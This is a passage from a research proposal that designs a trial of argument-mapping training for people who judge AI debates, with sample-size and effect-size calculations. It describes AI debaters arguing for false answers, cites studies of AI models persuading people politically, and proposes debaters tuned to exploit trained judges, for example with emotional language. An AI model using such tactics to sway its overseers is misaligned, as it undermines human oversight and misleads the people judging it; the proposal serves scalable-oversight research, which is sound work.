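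Other studies taught people about AI instead of about arguments. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a one-paragraph warning that AI models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked with a model that tried to change their political views. Views moved about eight points on a 100-point scale without the warning, and the warning cut that movement by 48%.

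These political questions had no correct answers, so they can't show whether people who became harder to persuade also became more accurate. Being harder to persuade can make judges less accurate. In Carro and colleagues' debates, if a warning had halved the number of judges who changed their minds in each direction, final accuracy would have been about 49% instead of 57.6%.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. Its 274 participants either played a language model in training or watched a video on the history of AI. The players had 42% lower odds of being persuaded afterwards, but one of the three tests was a request to donate to Save the Children, and refusing to donate is not a correct answer.

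Three studies measured how people handle right and wrong AI answers. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. Two days later, the pupils used a chatbot on science problems. When a poor prompt had produced a poor answer, trained pupils asked a follow-up question in 59% of attempts, and untrained pupils in 28%. Clerc and colleagues also conclude that trained pupils judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. However, the school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, and 27 pupils who attended it missed the test.

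*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) had a less welcome result. It randomly assigned 36 Estonian students to read either a text on ChatGPT's workings and limits or only the text's introduction. The students then solved eight puzzles with help from ChatGPT, which was wrong on four. Judged on wrong answers alone, the full text looked mildly useful, because its readers accepted 49% of them and the introduction-only group accepted 56%, though that difference could be chance. But the full-text group also rejected 37% of the correct answers, compared with 19% in the other group. Across all eight puzzles, the full-text group correctly accepted or rejected 57.2% of ChatGPT's answers, and the introduction-only group 62.5%.

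NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors reasoned less well about diagnoses than those who received suggestions without errors. The course did not fully protect them, but without an untrained group the trial can't show whether it reduced the harm.

### Three kinds of preparation

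A direct test would randomly assign judges to one of three groups:

- **Mapping.** Judges spend ten hours over several weeks mapping practice debates. For each line on the map, they say whether the reason supports the claim. They then give a verdict and learn which answer was right.
- **Practice.** Judges spend the same ten hours on the same debates, answer the same questions about flaws and get the same feedback, but work from the text without drawing anything.
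- **No training.** Judges go straight to the test, and can take the course once the trial is over.

Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of drawing maps, which no course-length study has done. The ten hours match the Melbourne students' average. The practice group could learn fact-checking instead, but that would suit a programme whose judges can look things up, and the judges in this trial can't.

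Half of each group would also see a ready-made map beside every test transcript. A separate AI model would draw these maps, and people would check them. If the maps help, a follow-up should compare them with plain lists of the same claims, because a map is also a summary.

A fourth group could read only Orchinik and Rand's warning, which would take each judge about a minute. If this group did as well as the others, a ten-hour course would be unnecessary.

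Researchers should tell all the judges the same thing about who wrote the debates and the maps. In *Label Over Logic* (2026), 505 people looked for fallacies in identical news comments labelled as the work of a person, an AI system or both, and the labels biased their judgements.

### Debates with known answers and labelled errors

The trial needs questions with known answers that the judges can't answer themselves. Carro and colleagues have published 100 such questions, ten on each of ten scientific and technological topics. The trial could use these for the debates on subjects that judges have not practised.

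The practice debates could use material from *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 2,400 usable items covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban. Each item is labelled correct or flawed, and experts have noted where or why the flawed ones fail. One AI debater could defend a correct solution and the other a flawed one.

With these labels, researchers can check whether judges reject an answer for the right reason. Most earlier work has measured only whether the verdict was correct. A judge who rejects a bad proof because of a harmless step is right by luck and will get other proofs wrong. The collection also includes arguments that correctly call a computer program faulty but blame the wrong part of it. These arguments would make a good test of whether a course has taught judges to evaluate reasons instead of conclusions.

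The number of items can be misleading, though, because the 40 law solutions come in sets of four. They cover only about ten questions, and a judge who happens to understand one question will do well on all four of its solutions.

Researchers should also record what kind of error each debate contains. Wang and colleagues examined 60 maps of reasoning that led to wrong answers. Ten left out essential evidence, 26 contained false evidence and 30 drew a wrong conclusion from sound evidence (some had more than one fault). A map can't show that evidence is false, so if judges improved equally on all three kinds of error, that would suggest that something other than mapping, such as effort, caused the improvement.

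### Tests straight away and eight weeks later

Each judge would read 20 debates in the week after training, ten on practised subjects and ten on new ones. Eight weeks later, with no refresher, they would judge another 20 unseen debates. Gains from an hour's lesson in argument structure disappeared within four weeks, so an immediate test alone would be weak evidence of how judges would perform on the job.

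In half of the later debates, the experimenters would give both AI systems the judges' course materials and tell them to win over judges who had taken the course. This is a weaker test than training debaters against those judges, but it takes far fewer resources and might expose obvious weaknesses. One likely tactic is emotional language. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) reports that when language models reframed arguments to be more emotional, people's accuracy at detecting fallacies fell by 5.5% in relative terms.

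Untrained judges should see these debates too. If both groups' accuracy fell by the same amount, the debaters would have argued better. If only the trained judges' accuracy fell, the debaters would have found a weakness in the course.

### What to measure

Judge accuracy would be the main outcome. Judges would also point to the claim they thought was wrong, and they would state a probability for each answer so that researchers can calculate a Brier score.

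Each judge should also assess ten single solutions, five of them flawed, to measure how often judges accept flawed reasoning (over-trust) and how often they reject sound reasoning. A debate can't show whether a judge has become suspicious of everything, because the judge has to pick one side anyway.

Accuracy on such items depends on how many of them are flawed. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, give the extreme case of a judge who believes whatever the AI system says. If the system chooses its own answers and is usually truthful, that judge gets an excellent score without supervising anything. They propose measuring how much better an AI system does by arguing for the truth:

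log(p₁) − log(p₂),

where p₁ is the probability the judge gives to an answer when the system argues for a true one, and p₂ is the probability when it argues for a false one. If the judge believes true arguments with probability 0.8 and false ones with probability 0.6, the difference is 0.29. Suppose a course makes the judge more suspicious across the board, so that the figures fall to 0.6 and 0.45. The difference is still 0.29, so the course has given the system no extra reason to be honest.

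The analysis should also separate judges whose first guess was right from those whose first guess was wrong. The equivalent split mattered in Recchia and colleagues' chatbot experiment, where rival arguments made a clear difference only when the chatbot was wrong. Recruiting roughly equal numbers of judges with true and false beliefs about the general topic, as Carro and colleagues did, makes this comparison easier.

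The split also matters when judges hear from a single AI consultant. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports that the accuracy of judges with mainstream views fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the consultant disagreed with what they already believed. A course that made people stick to their first answers would have protected these judges but harmed those who started out wrong.

Time matters because a programme could use it for more judges instead. Suppose a trained judge takes 18 minutes to map a debate and is right 82% of the time, while untrained judges take six minutes and are right 76% of the time. Three untrained judges would take the same 18 minutes in total. If their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right about 85% of the time, more often than the trained judge. For the course to be worth it, mapping would have to be faster, or the untrained judges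 would have to tend to make the same errors.

### How many judges

Suppose judges in the practice group are right 76% of the time, between the scores of the general public and those of practised judges, and that mapping would raise this to 82%. If every verdict were independent of the others, the number needed in each group would be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, a four in five chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The square brackets hold the amount that right and wrong verdicts vary by chance. With the numbers filled in,

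n = 7.84 × (0.182 + 0.148) / 0.06² ≈ 720.

The difference is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of verdicts.

With 20 debates per judge, 720 verdicts would take only 36 judges. But verdicts by the same person are not independent, because a good judge will be right on more of them than a poor one. Researchers measure this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from differences between judges. If it is 0.05, the trial needs more verdicts by a factor of

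1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95.

That makes about 1,400 verdicts, or 70 judges in each group.

The 0.05 correlation is a guess, and implies that judges' underlying accuracies have a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points. Estimates from Michael and colleagues' judges imply about 5.5 points, which would make the correlation about 0.02 and reduce the number of judges needed to 50. But those judges were mostly experienced debaters, and members of the public probably vary more in accuracy.

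People who judge 20 debates may also learn from one debate how to handle the next. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each person a single debate, but a training trial that did the same would have to give ten hours of training to 720 people per group instead of 70. Randomising the order of the 20 debates and withholding the answers until the end would limit the problem.

The 70 judges in each group include those with and without ready-made maps, because the comparison between kinds of training averages over both. To detect whether training helps six points more with a map than without one, the trial would need four times as many judges.

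### How many questions

Questions vary as well as judges. In Puppart and Aru's experiment, students rejected ChatGPT's correct answer 44% of the time on one puzzle and 14% on another. If all the groups judge the same debates, these differences in difficulty largely cancel out when the groups are compared. But training may help a lot on some questions and not at all on others, in which case the result depends on which questions the researchers chose.

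Suppose the benefit of training varies between questions with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. (Nobody has measured this for debates, so a pilot should.) To have 80% power to detect a six-point gain, the trial's standard error must be no more than 6 / 2.8 = 2.14 points, and the square of that is about 4.6. The questions alone contribute 10² divided by the number of questions:

- With 20 questions they contribute 5, which is already over the limit. No number of judges would be enough.
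- With 100 questions they contribute 1. That leaves 3.6 for the judges, so each group needs 70 × 4.6 / 3.6, or about 90 judges.

Each judge would therefore read 20 debates chosen at random from 100. There would be 270 judges in three groups of 90. If 30% dropped out, the researchers would have to recruit about 390, and the two trained groups would spend a total of 2,600 hours on their courses.

Earlier experiments weren't designed to detect gains this small. Carro et al. and Wang et al. both chose their sample sizes to detect what statisticians call a medium effect. For two groups of people who each give one verdict, at around 76% accuracy, that would be a difference of about 21 points.

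### How large a gain to expect

A gain of six percentage points may be too much to hope for. A rough estimate of the gain is the improvement on the trained skill, in standard deviations, times the share of it that transfers to judging debates, times the number of percentage points that one standard deviation of judging skill corresponds to. That last number is 9.5 if the intraclass correlation is 0.05.

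Argument mapping's advantage is at most about 0.3 standard deviations over other reasoning courses and about 0.6 over no critical thinking training. Students gained a third as much on the LSAT as on the California test, which is the best available estimate of how much of the gain transfers. The share that transfers to judging debates may be lower, since the LSAT is still a reasoning test.

| Assumptions | Gain on trained skill | Share that transfers | Points per standard deviation | Expected rise in accuracy |
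|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping compared with other training | 0.3 | 1/3 | 9.5 | 1.0 point |
| Mapping compared with no training | 0.6 | 1/3 | 9.5 | 1.9 points |
| The same, if judges differ less in skill | 0.6 | 1/3 | 5.5 | 1.1 points |
| The same, if nothing transfers | 0.6 | 0 | 9.5 | 0 |
| An excellent course, most of which transfers | 0.8 | 2/3 | 9.5 | 5.1 points |

Even the most hopeful row falls short of six points. The count of errors in Michael and colleagues' debates suggested about three points if mapping prevented half of the missed arguments, so one to three points is a reasonable expectation. Gains of that size need far larger trials, even before allowing for variation between questions:

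| Rise in accuracy | Independent verdicts per group | Judges per group, 20 debates each |
|---|---|---|
| 76% to 82% | 720 | 70 |
| 76% to 79% | 3,030 | 300 |
| 76% to 78% | 6,940 | 680 |
| 76% to 77% | 28,200 | 2,750 |

A trial would need about 400 questions and 380 judges per group to detect a three-point gain, once variation between questions is included. The smaller trial, with 90 judges per group, would have only about a 15% chance of detecting a two-point gain.

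Researchers could improve those odds by choosing debates where mapping has most to offer. If an overall gain of two points came entirely from the one-third of debates in which judges tend to miss an argument, the gain in those debates would be six points. A small pilot with untrained judges could identify them. A trial using only those debates would need just 90 judges per group, but its result would overstate the gain to expect in ordinary use.

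### Which results would count for or against training

The strongest result in favour of mapping training would be if the mapping group beat the practice group by three points or more on new subjects, and kept most of that lead after eight weeks and against debaters who knew about the course. The mapping group should also be better at pointing to the real error. If they gave more correct verdicts without finding more errors, they might have learned to spot a quirk of the debaters, such as the honest side quoting more.

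If both trained groups beat the untrained judges by the same amount, the improvement would come from practice, and a programme could leave out the maps. If untrained judges with ready-made maps did as well as trained judges, a programme could supply maps instead of running the course.

A draw between mapping and practice would be harder to interpret. With 90 judges per group, the margin of error on the difference would be about four points either way, so a draw would rule out a large advantage for mapping but not a useful one of three points. The larger trial would reduce the margin to about two points, so a draw there would be good evidence that ten hours of mapping is not worth choosing over ten hours of practice.

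Supporters of mapping could still say that ten hours was too little or that the teaching was poor. Researchers should therefore give everyone short tests of structure skill and evaluation skill after the training. If the mapping group did no better on these tests, the course failed to teach the skills, and the trial can't show whether they transfer to judging debates. If the group did better on the tests but not on the debates, the skills did not transfer. The trial couldn't rule out a larger effect from a course as long as the Princeton seminar.

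Drop-out could easily bias the comparison, because impatient judges will leave the mapping group if they find the training tedious but stay in the untrained group. Orchinik and Rand lost about 1% of participants after random assignment in their first experiment and about 10% in their second, even though those sessions lasted only one conversation. Researchers should invite everyone to the final test, including people who abandoned the course, and count them in the group they were assigned to.

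Judges working at home might also paste a debate into a chatbot and copy its verdict. Today's models could answer many of these questions, and if untrained judges cheated more than trained ones, the experiment could miss a real benefit of training. *Label Over Logic* rejected submissions that were suspiciously fast or looked AI-generated, but a copied choice between two answers leaves no such trace. Holding the tests in a supervised room would be safer, though recruiting 270 judges would be harder.
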